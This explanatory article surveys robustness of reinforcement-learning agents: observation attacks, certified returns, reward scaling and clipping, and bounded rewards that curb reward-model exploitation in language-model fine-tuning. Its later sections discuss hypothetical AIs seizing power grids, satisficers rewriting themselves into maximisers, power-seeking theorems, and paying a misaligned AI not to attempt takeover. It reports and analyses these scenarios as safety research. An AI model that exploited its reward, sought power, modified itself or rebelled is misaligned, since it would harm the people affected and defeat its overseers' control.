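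They tested the penalty against several attacks on the observations. In Hopper, an ordinary PPO agent averaged 3,168 without disturbance and 2,915 with random noise, but only 734 under the strongest attack. An agent trained with one version of the penalty averaged 3,704 without disturbance and 1,224 under the strongest attack. In Humanoid, the strongest attack reduced ordinary PPO's average from 5,271 to 884, but reduced the average with the best-performing version of the penalty only from 6,624 to 6,074. Training on attacked observations without the penalty worked badly. A Hopper agent attacked on half its training steps averaged only 174 even without disturbance.

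Scores in the Atari game Pong run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point. An ordinary deep Q-network scored 21, but an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range reduced its score to −21, the largest loss this bounded scale permits. With the penalty, the agent still scored 21 under attack.

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, build the smoothness into the network instead. They point out that a penalty can limit what the network is able to represent and so reduce performance, especially when the network has to withstand strong corruption. Their network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any single input. If no input is off by more than 0.01, the top score can fall by at most 0.01 and the runner-up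 can rise by at most 0.01. So if the top score leads by more than 0.02, the agent is guaranteed to take the same action as it would with correct observations.

If the margin is large enough in every state, the agent loses no value, whatever the reward range. The agent can also check the margin during use from the corrupted observation, because the true state lies within the same distance of it. The guarantee only ensures that the agent does as well as it would with clean observations, and it learns how to act on those from a teacher. Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary network as the teacher, then train the smooth network to copy its actions, with an extra term that widens the margin where the two agree.

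### Certified returns and tolerable errors

Guaranteeing every action is often too demanding. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee all of the agent's actions in Pong, but only 47.5% of them in RoadRunner, another Atari game. They thought total reward was impossible to guarantee for most tasks because the world's dynamics are too complex. Later researchers added noise to the observations and sampled many episodes, which let them guarantee total reward with high probability.

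Li and colleagues extend this method to risk-sensitive agents. They score returns with an exponential utility, which is roughly the mean return minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the returns. They then use the sampled episodes to calculate the lowest score that a corruption of a given size could produce, with a margin for sampling error that grows with the range of the sampled quantity. Because this is a lower bound on the score itself, a weak agent cannot get a high certificate just because corruption would reduce its score only slightly.

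To make the calculation feasible, they assume the corruption affects only the first observation. Their limit on the size of the corruption applies to the whole episode, so a steady error soon reaches it. An error of 0.1 at each of 100 steps totals 1 under the usual Euclidean measure, which is the upper end of the range they tested in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task.

Moderate risk aversion during training generally raised the certified floor, but too much lowered it. For example, in a machine-maintenance problem where a repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5, a more risk-averse agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so its decision is more likely to stay the same if it misreads the wear somewhat. An extremely risk-averse agent repairs so early that the extra repairs cost more than the added robustness is worth.

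The agents discussed so far act only on their latest observation. Others maintain a belief, a probability for each possible state, and update it using a model of their sensors. If a sensor degrades and the model stays the same, the error in one belief carries over to the next. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) gives explicit bounds on the value lost in this case.

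Their bounds require the sensor's error to be measured in total variation distance, and they prove that a measure that treats small displacements as small errors does not suffice. Suppose a robot's sensor reads 0.001 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one. If the sensor wears out and always reads 0, it is never off by more than 0.001, but the robot can no longer tell wet floors from dry ones.

Engineers can also start from the loss they are willing to accept. If the delivery robot may lose 5, Theorem 2 permits a shift in action probabilities of 0.73%, and the bound of Zhang and colleagues permits 0.025%. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, calculate how much the probabilities in the sensor model can change before a specific policy in a specific world loses more than the allowed amount. A larger permitted error can never improve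 the worst case, so they can find this limit by repeatedly halving the search interval, and ten halvings locate it to within 0.001. The method handles problems with tens of thousands of states.

The loss depends on whether the agent's fault is fixed or varies with its history. In an example from Kraske and colleagues, a rover can cross a sandy corridor if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. The grains are actually large and angular, so the corridor is impassable. If the rover correctly reads them as large but misreads them as smooth, it drives into the sand. If it misreads them as both small and smooth, it safely takes the long way round. A fixed fault misreads texture equally often whether or not the rover got the size right, so some of the damage cancels out. A fault that varies with the rover's history can send it into the sand in both cases, by misreading texture only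 when the rover got the size right.

The tolerable error for faults that vary with history is therefore never larger than for fixed faults, so it is a safe limit for both. The time needed to compute it grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas for fixed faults the time can grow exponentially. Both versions assume that readings with zero probability in the original sensor model remain impossible, so the guarantee does not cover a cracked lens that produces images unlike any in the model.

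## Rescaling, clipping and saturating rewards

Most of the bounds so far are proportional to the reward range or to the value function range, which shrinks when the rewards do. This suggests a cheap way to make an agent safe:

1. Under a given distribution shift, an agent can lose at most a constant times its reward range.
2. Designers can make the reward range as small as they like.
3. Designers can therefore make the harm an agent does under distribution shift as small as they like.

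Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. They imply only that the lost value can be small when measured in units of reward, which the designers choose.

### Changing the unit

The delivery robot on the waxed floor has a 1% chance per step of stalling permanently. With γ = 0.99, this lowers its value from 100 to 50.3, and the loss of 49.7 equals the tight bound. If the designers divide every reward by 1,000, the loss and the bound both shrink to 0.0497, but the robot stalls as often as before and the same number of parcels fail to arrive.

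In general, suppose designers replace each reward r with ar + b, where a is positive, in a world where episodes never end. The value of every policy then changes from V(s) to

aV(s) + b/(1−γ)

In a task that never ends, replacing each reward r with ar + b, where a > 0, leaves the ranking of policies the same in every state, so the best policy stays the same. Dividing rewards by 1,000 is the case a = 0.001 and b = 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 5 to every reward raises every value by 500 and has no other effect.

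To compare losses on different scales, one can divide the loss by the largest possible loss, which is the reward range times the effective horizon. This normalised loss is 0.497 for the robot on either scale. The tight bound of Lobel and Parr, divided in the same way, becomes

1 − (1−γ) / (1 − γ(1−δ))

The reward range cancels, leaving only the discount factor and the size of the shift. Shrinking the robot's rewards does not reduce its normalised loss, but teaching it to recover from a stall within five steps reduces the loss from 0.497 to 0.046.

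### When an episode can end early

Adding a constant does change behaviour if the agent can end the episode, because it collects the constant only while the episode lasts. Suppose the robot has a weak battery and earns only 0.4 per step, for a value of 40. Driving down an open stairwell would end the episode and all further reward, so the robot avoids it. Now the designers subtract 1 from every reward, which leaves the reward range at 1. The robot earns −0.6 per step, for a value of −60, while the stairwell still gives 0, so driving down it becomes the best action.

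Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and show that, for this agent, death is equivalent to staying forever in a state with a reward of 0. If all rewards are positive, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

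The reversal happens because the implicit reward after an episode ends stays at 0 while the other rewards shift. Designers can prevent it by making that reward explicit and shifting it too. If the robot received −1 for every step after its fall, the stairwell would have a value of −100 and the robot would again prefer to keep driving.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable enough. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, since an agent that threw itself down a flight of stairs, for example, could hurt someone standing at the bottom.

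### When the scale matters

Scale also matters when the reward competes with something that does not shrink along with it. In fine-tuning a language model, the usual competitor is a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the model moves away from the base model it started as. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model) × e^(reward/β)

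*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a base model answers a political question with a left-leaning view 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values these answers at 1 and 2. With β = 1, training on those values raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%. Widening the gap between the two rewards from 1 to 3 raises it to 69%. Dividing the original rewards by 1,000 would leave the share almost unchanged from the base model, at 10.01%, because it is equivalent to multiplying β by 1,000.

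When training penalizes KL divergence from the base model with weight β, a small reward range limits how far the best policy can move from that model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the best policy's gain in mean reward is exactly β times the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the new policy and the base model. Since the gain cannot exceed the reward range, the divergence is at most the range divided by β. The formula for the best policy also implies that no answer can become more than e^(range/β) times as likely as it was under the base model.

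Suppose the base model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million attempts. With a reward range of 1 and β = 1, the trained policy gives it at most 2.7 times in a million. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 2%. With β = 0.005, the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Designers could get the same protection by raising β instead of narrowing the reward range. The protection also depends on the base model. If an unfamiliar prompt leads the base model to give the dangerous answer half the time, the limit guarantees nothing, even with β = 1.

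Large rewards can also disrupt learning. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) analyse a neural network that learns to predict values. When the values double, the adjustments to the network's lower layers quadruple, because both the error and the weights that carry it backwards have doubled. Such large adjustments can leave the network making poor predictions. Scaling down the rewards can therefore produce a more competent agent, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

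### Clipping

Unlike rescaling, clipping can change which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for an ordinary parcel and 100 for urgent medicine, and could deliver three ordinary parcels in the time it takes to deliver the medicine. It should deliver the medicine and earn 100 instead of 3. If the designers clip rewards at 1, the three parcels earn 3 and the medicine earns 1, so the robot leaves the medicine at the depot. Clipping has reduced the bound on lost reward by a factor of 100, but the robot now does worse even on a dry floor. Clipping large penalties can similarly make serious damage count no more than a scratch.

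Mnih and colleagues made clipping a standard technique in 2015 with their deep Q-network, which learned a varied set of Atari games with one group of settings. A point in Pong is worth 1, whereas a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, so the team clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 to make the same settings work for every game. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the agent then mostly maximises how often it scores instead of how much. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

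Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as an alternative to clipping. It normalizes the values the network is learning, using their running mean and standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the game's own units stay the same. The agent can still distinguish the reward for eating a ghost from the reward for eating a pellet, and no single large reward can disrupt learning.

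*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested Pop-Art on a single agent that played 57 Atari games. With clipped rewards, the agent's median score was 110% of human performance, compared with about 60% for the same kind of agent without Pop-Art. When rewards were not clipped, the median was 101% with Pop-Art and close to 0% without it. Clipping made much less difference to the agent with Pop-Art, which suggests that clipping helped mainly by stabilizing learning. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari agents mostly compressed their value estimates with a smooth function instead.

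### Bounded rewards for language models

The strongest evidence for bounding rewards comes from language models. Fu and colleagues compared their sigmoid reward with seven other methods for preventing a model from exploiting flaws in its reward model. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on examples of good answers and trained a reward model that picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time. They then trained the language model with PPO for one pass through roughly 33,000 prompts, using a KL penalty coefficient of 0.005.

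The table shows how the trained models did on two sets of prompts outside the training data. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another language model compared each answer with the one the fine-tuned model gave before reinforcement learning. The win rate is adjusted for answer length, and 50% means no improvement. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10. In the formulas, r is the reward model's score, and μ and s are its running mean and standard deviation.

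| Training reward | Formula | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Average length | Score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Standardised | (r − μ)/s | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipped | r, cut off at μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
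| Min-max scaled | (r − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Centred sigmoid | sigmoid of (r − reference score) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

During training on the unshaped reward, the reward model's scores kept rising while the quality of the answers collapsed. One model, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, produced a meaningless string of technical and celestial words. Another, asked to compare the price of a trip to the Caribbean with one to Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

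Fu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the reward should have a bound, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. To test the bound, they trained models for two passes with different fixed ceilings on the score. Lower ceilings gave better answers despite lower scores, as did a stronger KL penalty.

They repeated the comparison between the sigmoid and the unshaped reward on another dataset with four base models. Under PPO, training on the unshaped reward made one model decline gradually and two collapse, with Gemma2-9B's win rate falling to zero. The sigmoid prevented all three failures. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with either reward. Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons by hand and preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

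### Why clipping failed and the sigmoid worked

The clipped reward in this experiment has a range of just two standard deviations at any moment, but its limits follow the running mean of the scores. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the upper limit is 3. As the model learns to score 3 or more, the mean rises, perhaps to 6, which raises the limit to 7. The model can therefore always gain more reward by raising its score further. Standardising by a running mean has the same weakness. The sigmoid instead compares each answer's score with that of an answer from the starting model, which does not improve during training. Once an answer scores 5 points above this reference, any further rise adds less than 0.007 to the reward.

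The sigmoid also flattens roughly where the reward model becomes unreliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preferences matched the judge's only up to about an 80% predicted chance that the new answer was better than the reference, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid's slope falls from 0.25 at the reference to 0.16 at 1.4 points and 0.007 at 5 points, so the incentive to raise the score weakens as the score becomes less informative.

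A curve with the same bounds can fail if it is steep at the wrong scores. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid with its midpoint 3 points above the reference. The model learned slowly at first and later exploited the reward model. This curve adds almost no reward for improvements near the reference, where the score is informative, and is steepest where the reward model's preference has already reached 95%.

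Min-max scaling must work for a different reason, since at any moment it only rescales the scores and adds a constant. It probably helps because it makes the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. The lowest and highest scores so far are much further apart than one standard deviation, so each extra point of score adds much less reward than under standardisation. When training continued for a second pass, however, the win rate with min-max scaling fell, while the sigmoid's held up.

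Fu and colleagues also argue that bounded rewards stabilize the critic, a second network that PPO uses to predict future reward. The critic's error was much smaller and steadier with the sigmoid reward. They prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They use γ = 0.999, which makes this limit a million, so the theorem alone explains little. However, the sigmoid reward arrives only once, at the end of an answer, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25.

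Wang and colleagues tested fixed caps on reward without training the language model. They used a reward model to steer its choice of each token, or piece of a word. The method picks the token with the highest sum of log-probability under the base model and reward divided by β. With weak steering (a large β), uncapped rewards did not make the answers worse. With stronger steering, uncapped scores rose, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the answers as at least as good as the base model's. Caps of 5 and 2 both gave better answers under strong steering, and the cap of 2 prevented the decline altogether.

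A designer who caps a reward must still choose how it behaves below the cap. Wang and colleagues prove that if the scores correctly measure what the user wants, the best reward between 0 and B gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. In their political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, so the neutral answer gets 3 and the left-leaning one gets 0. In practice, a sharp threshold worked well only with a small B. With a large B, it pulled the model too far from its usual behaviour, and a sigmoid around the threshold did better. The sigmoid's usefulness therefore depends partly on errors in the scores and on how the model generates its answers.

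### When training standardises the rewards anyway

The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, another common method for training language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying all rewards in a group by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the advantages. Dividing every reward by 1,000 therefore changes nothing, even with a KL penalty, if the penalty is applied after the advantages are computed.

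A sigmoid can still make a difference because, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, standardising removes only such linear changes. Suppose four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 10 points above the reference, and the last owes its score to a flaw in the reward model:

| Points above the reference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from raw scores | −0.82 | −0.57 | −0.32 | 1.70 |
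| Advantage with the sigmoid | −1.49 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 1.19 |

The raw scores discourage the good answer at 2 points, while the sigmoid encourages it. The flawed answer still has the largest advantage.

Standardising also undoes much of the flattening. If the four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference, their sigmoid rewards differ by less than 0.007. GRPO still turns these differences into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, nearly as large as those from the raw scores. In the PPO experiments of Fu and colleagues, the KL penalty is part of the reward and outweighs such small differences. In their GRPO experiments, the penalty is applied separately, after standardising has restored the differences.

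Their results fit this account, although they put more weight on GRPO having no critic to destabilise. With the unshaped reward under GRPO, the win rate of Llama3.1-8B fell from about 68% to 52% as its scores rose. With the sigmoid, the win rate also fell but ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B-Base finished slightly better without the sigmoid, at 84% compared with 81%.

Standardising rewards can cancel the effect of penalising some errors more heavily. If two answers in a group of four are right and two are wrong, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) identifies this problem in earlier work that tried to make models more cautious by raising the penalty for wrong answers. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so most of the effect of the higher penalty disappeared.

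Even a small, bounded reward can dominate training. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent received 10 for success and 0 for failure. It also received rewards when its predictions of the next observation became more accurate and penalties when they became less accurate. These could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for success.

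Early in training, all the episodes in a group often fail. Their main rewards are then identical, and the small prediction rewards supply most of the variation. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which amplifies these small differences to full strength. The agent learns to stay where it can easily predict what it will see, so it fails more often and produces more groups in which every episode fails. In every run that kept both the prediction reward and the usual standardisation, the agent ended up predicting perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Reducing the prediction reward to a tenth of its size made no difference.

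When Wang kept subtracting the mean but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the success rate rose from 1.0% to 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% of an agent trained without the prediction reward. Wang says this qualifies the boundedness principle of Fu and colleagues, because a bound on the reward does not protect an agent if a later step of the training algorithm rescales the reward.

### Overoptimisation and distribution shift

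The language-model experiments mainly concern overoptimisation, in which training continues to raise the proxy reward after the answers have stopped improving. This involves a kind of distribution shift, because the reward model learns from ordinary answers and training then moves the language model towards answers unlike any of those. But the training causes this shift, and engineers can halt it by stopping early. A robot on a waxed floor, by contrast, faces a change that comes from outside, after training has ended.

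The unshaped model's answers had already collapsed on prompts like those in training, so its win rate of 0.1% on AlpacaEval is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar prompts. Fu and colleagues also report that the sigmoid did little to improve each model's best result during training. It mainly kept the model near its best for longer, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. Measuring an effect under distribution shift would require stopping both kinds of training when the models were equally good on familiar prompts and then comparing them on increasingly unfamiliar ones, which none of these experiments did.

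A2C failed in the lava world when the bridge was moved, and the deep Q-network failed in Pong when the pixels were slightly altered, even though both agents had bounded rewards. The policies they had learned did not work under the new conditions, and smaller rewards would not have corrected them.

The token-by-token steering that Wang and colleagues tested is a partial exception, because the reward continues to act while the model is in use. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, the chosen token's probability under the base model is always at least e^(−B/β) times that of the base model's most likely token. For B = 2 and β = 1, that factor is 13.5%. This guarantee holds for any prompt, including unfamiliar ones, no matter how wrong the reward model is. However, it requires a lower bound on rewards as well as an upper bound, and the experiment imposed only an upper bound. If the reward model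 gave the base model's most likely token a score of −50, the method could still choose a token that is extremely unlikely under the base model.

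## Agents that can have enough

Clipping and saturating limit the training signal, but a bound can also apply to the trained agent's own utility. An agent with satiable utility gains little from resources beyond a modest amount, so one might hope that it will do its job and then stop. This would be useful under distribution shift, because an agent in use may find opportunities it never had in training, such as access to a company's bank account. Whether training can produce such an agent and whether the agent would be safe are separate questions.

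### Always a little more certain

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist at the end and 0 otherwise, so any beyond the first million are worth nothing to it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that such an agent still would not stop, because it can never be completely sure that it has reached its target. It may have miscounted, or its sensors may be faulty, so it can always raise its expected utility a little by counting again or by acquiring more resources to guard against mistakes.

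Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of success if it only runs its factory, and a 99.9% chance if it also seizes other factories and the power grid so that nobody can interrupt production. Its expected utility is 0.99 under the first plan and 0.999 under the second, so a maximiser chooses the second, however small the difference. Its utility function contains nothing about the people who depend on the power grid, so harm to them does not count against the plan.

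This objection assumes that the drastic plan is very likely to work. If failure leaves the agent with a utility of 0, the agent prefers the drastic plan only when its chance of success exceeds the modest plan's expected utility. An agent that gave itself a 90% chance of seizing the grid would run the factory instead.

The risk of failure restrains the agent only if failure could leave it worse off. Suppose it has already made the paperclips and is 99% sure it has made enough. It could try to seize more factories, with a 10% chance of success, and success would make it certain of meeting its target. If a failed attempt leaves the existing paperclips untouched, trying raises the agent's certainty from 99% to 99.1%, so it tries. If a failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading people to destroy the paperclips, the agent needs about a 50% chance of success before it will try. If they would certainly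 destroy the paperclips, it needs more than a 99% chance.

### Rounding probabilities and charging for effort

Designers could make the agent ignore small differences in probability. Rounding to the nearest percentage point does not work here, because 99.9% becomes 100% and the drastic plan's lead grows from 0.9 points to 1. Rounding down turns both plans into 99%, but it would also widen the gap between a modest plan at 98.9% and a drastic one at 99% from 0.1 points to 1. Treating everything from 99% upwards as certain removes the motive for the drastic plan in this example, but the motive returns if the best modest plan has only a 95% chance.

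Rounding also makes an agent ignore small risks that add up. An agent that rounds a 0.4% risk of an accident down to zero has no reason to limit how often it takes that risk. If it takes the risk 100 times, the chance of at least one accident is 33%.

Penalizing the agent for effort works better. Suppose the modest plan takes 1 unit of effort and the drastic plan takes 100, and each unit reduces the agent's utility by 0.0001. The modest plan then scores 0.9899 and the drastic one 0.989, so the agent chooses the modest plan and runs its factory. A small penalty is enough because the ceiling on utility leaves at most 0.01 to gain over the modest plan.

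The same penalty on effort does not work if the agent's utility has no ceiling. If utility is the number of paperclips and the drastic plan would make a trillion, the penalty has to exceed ten billion paperclips per unit of effort to deter the agent. A penalty that large also outweighs the million paperclips the agent would get from running the factory, so it does nothing.

Even with a ceiling, the charge has to cover everything a plan sets in motion. If the agent can write a short program that seizes the factories, its own effort may be only 2 units instead of 100. The drastic plan then adds only 0.0001 to the agent's charge and gains it 0.009. Designers could raise the charge above 0.009 per unit, but they would have to know in advance how little effort the agent would need to delegate the work.

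### Satisficers

A maximiser with a bounded utility still looks for the best plan. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, a rule that the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s. If the paperclip agent accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, and both running the factory and seizing the power grid meet that threshold, it has no reason to prefer one over the other.

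Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes a satisficer that values every paperclip equally and has a target of nine expected paperclips. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would go on counting them. One commenter wrote the difference as two formulas, where E stands for the expected value:

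- satisficer: min(E[paperclips], 9)
- maximiser with a ceiling: E[min(paperclips, 9)]

The commenter then considered a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so the satisficer would accept the gamble, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. The maximiser with a ceiling values the gamble at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it would much rather make nine paperclips. A ceiling on utility therefore stops an agent from accepting long shots in a way that a target for expected utility does not.

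Armstrong argues that if a satisficer can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so it can expect at least as much utility as an agent that sometimes settles for less. Rewriting itself may also be simpler for the satisficer than working out a complicated plan. He concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless programmers can rule out every version of this shortcut.

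Several commenters doubted that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser. If it already expects to reach its target, it has no reason to change, and if it doesn't, it could make the choices that a maximiser would make. A commenter called BruceyB replied with an example set on a game show. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, he offers her ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect 9, so Sally can reach her target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

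If the satisficer could commit to a complete strategy before the game, it would plan to refuse the nine and would not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong took this as further support, because in this game such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser.

Another commenter replied that the problem arises only because Sally's utility keeps rising past the point where she is supposed to be satisfied. If her utility stops at nine, she expects 8.5 whether she takes nine paperclips or ten, and she gains nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser, just one with a bounded utility, and that the remaining disagreement was about the word "satisficer", which he used for agents that tend to become maximisers.

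The two kinds of agent still pose different risks. A maximiser with a ceiling takes a drastic plan only if it beats every modest one, whereas a satisficer may take a drastic plan that is merely good enough. The rewriting argument requires only that the satisficer's current course falls short of its target and that it can rewrite itself successfully, with no assumption about its chance of seizing power.

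Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility permanently above the target does not solve this. As one reply in the comments pointed out, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target. It would then receive no new information that could lower its expectations.

### Do satisficers seek power?

A satisficer is indifferent between all acceptable plans, so its safety depends on how it chooses among them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) analyses a satisficer that chooses at random. In the paper's main example, Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Going right counts as seeking power because it keeps more outcomes open.

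They assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible ways. With a threshold of 3, the satisficer chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. In two of the six cases, death is worth 0 and Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, death is one of the two acceptable outcomes and he survives half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two cases, equally likely in four and less likely in none. (A caption in the paper gives the share of cases that favour survival as two-thirds, which is right for a maximiser but not for this satisficer.)

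Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. If the options that require power include n relabelled copies of the options that don't, then at least n times as many possible utility assignments favour power as disfavour it. This holds for satisficers as well as maximisers, so satisficing does not remove the tendency to seek power.

The theorem also holds for agents that try to minimise their utility. Averaged over the six cases, Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time whether he maximises utility, minimises it, satisfices or picks at random, because two of the three outcomes require him to survive. The result therefore depends more on the number of options than on how much utility the agent seeks. Seeking less utility is little protection when far more outcomes require power than do not. If 500 outcomes are acceptable and only one of them does not require power, a satisficer that chooses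 at random picks one that requires power 99.8% of the time.

Designers could instead tell the satisficer to take the most modest option that meets its threshold. Suppose one of three outcomes is modest and the other two require power, with the same six assignments of utilities and the same threshold of 3. Random choice leads to the modest outcome a third of the time on average, whereas the new rule leads to it in four of the six cases. The theorem does not cover this rule, because the choice no longer depends only on expected utility. But the rule requires a reliable measure of how modest a plan is, which raises the same difficulty as the charge for effort.

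The Pac-Man example also assumes that the agent can bring about any outcome with certainty. The general theorem allows uncertain outcomes, but an option that requires power must have the same probabilities as a modest option. The theorem therefore does not directly cover an agent that can gain power only by risking everything it has.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also argues that although power may help an agent achieve most goals, this does not mean the agent will pursue it no matter what it must sacrifice, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He mainly criticises an earlier theorem that Turner and Tadepalli generalise, and he expects many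 of his points to apply to their work too. In Pac-Man, seeking power means only avoiding a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

### When a ceiling rules out the gamble

A ceiling on utility affects how much an agent will risk for power. An agent that values every paperclip equally prefers a 1% chance of a trillion paperclips to a sure million, because the gamble yields ten billion on average. If its utility stops rising at a million, the sure million gives it the maximum utility of 1 and the gamble gives it an expected utility of only 0.01, so it refuses the gamble and would refuse even a 99% chance of a trillion.

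The agent compares its chance of success with the expected utility it already has here, just as it does when it considers seizing the power grid. The case for ceilings assumes that a drastic plan carries a real risk of failure, but in Bostrom's objection the plan almost never fails.

The agent also has to be able to get close to its maximum utility. With the utility function w/(w + 10¹²), where w is wealth in dollars, the maximum is 1, but a sure million dollars is worth only about 0.000001. A 1% chance of a trillion dollars is worth 0.005, so the agent takes the gamble.

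Valuing each extra dollar less than the last is not enough either. An agent with utility ln(1 + w) does this, but its utility has no ceiling. It prefers a 50% chance of slightly more than a million dollars to a sure thousand. For any chance of success above zero, some prize is large enough that it would take the gamble.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, turns this reasoning into a proposal. Suppose developers accidentally create an AI that cares only about paperclips. If it cooperates, it gets no paperclips, so it has nothing to lose by trying to take over. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it and letting it spend the money more or less as it likes. But if the AI values each additional unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, the developers would have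 to offer it more than half the universe.

Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to have a utility function close to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α determines how quickly extra money loses its appeal. With α = 0.01, the AI's utility is 0.63 at $100, 0.98 at $394 and 0.9997 at $800.

In the main example, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success brings an enormous fortune and failure leaves the AI with nothing, so rebelling has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. If it cooperates, the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay it the promised x dollars and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

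0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, or x > 100 ln 51 ≈ 393.2, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if the AI gives itself a chance q of successful rebellion and thinks that the developers will pay with probability p, the necessary offer is

x > (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q))

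The table compares this AI with one that values all resources equally:

| Chance of successful rebellion | Chance of payment | Offer needed when α = 0.01 | Offer needed if the AI values all resources equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | $1 | 1% of the universe |
| 50% | 99% | $70 | 51% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | 91% of the universe |
| 98% | 99% | $460 | 99% of the universe |
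| 99% or more | 99% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

The required payment is inversely proportional to α and stays small until the chance of successful rebellion comes very close to the chance of payment. With α = 0.000001, the AI is almost indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,001, yet about $3.94 million is enough to outweigh a 50% chance of ruling the universe. Developers therefore do not have to set α to an exact value.

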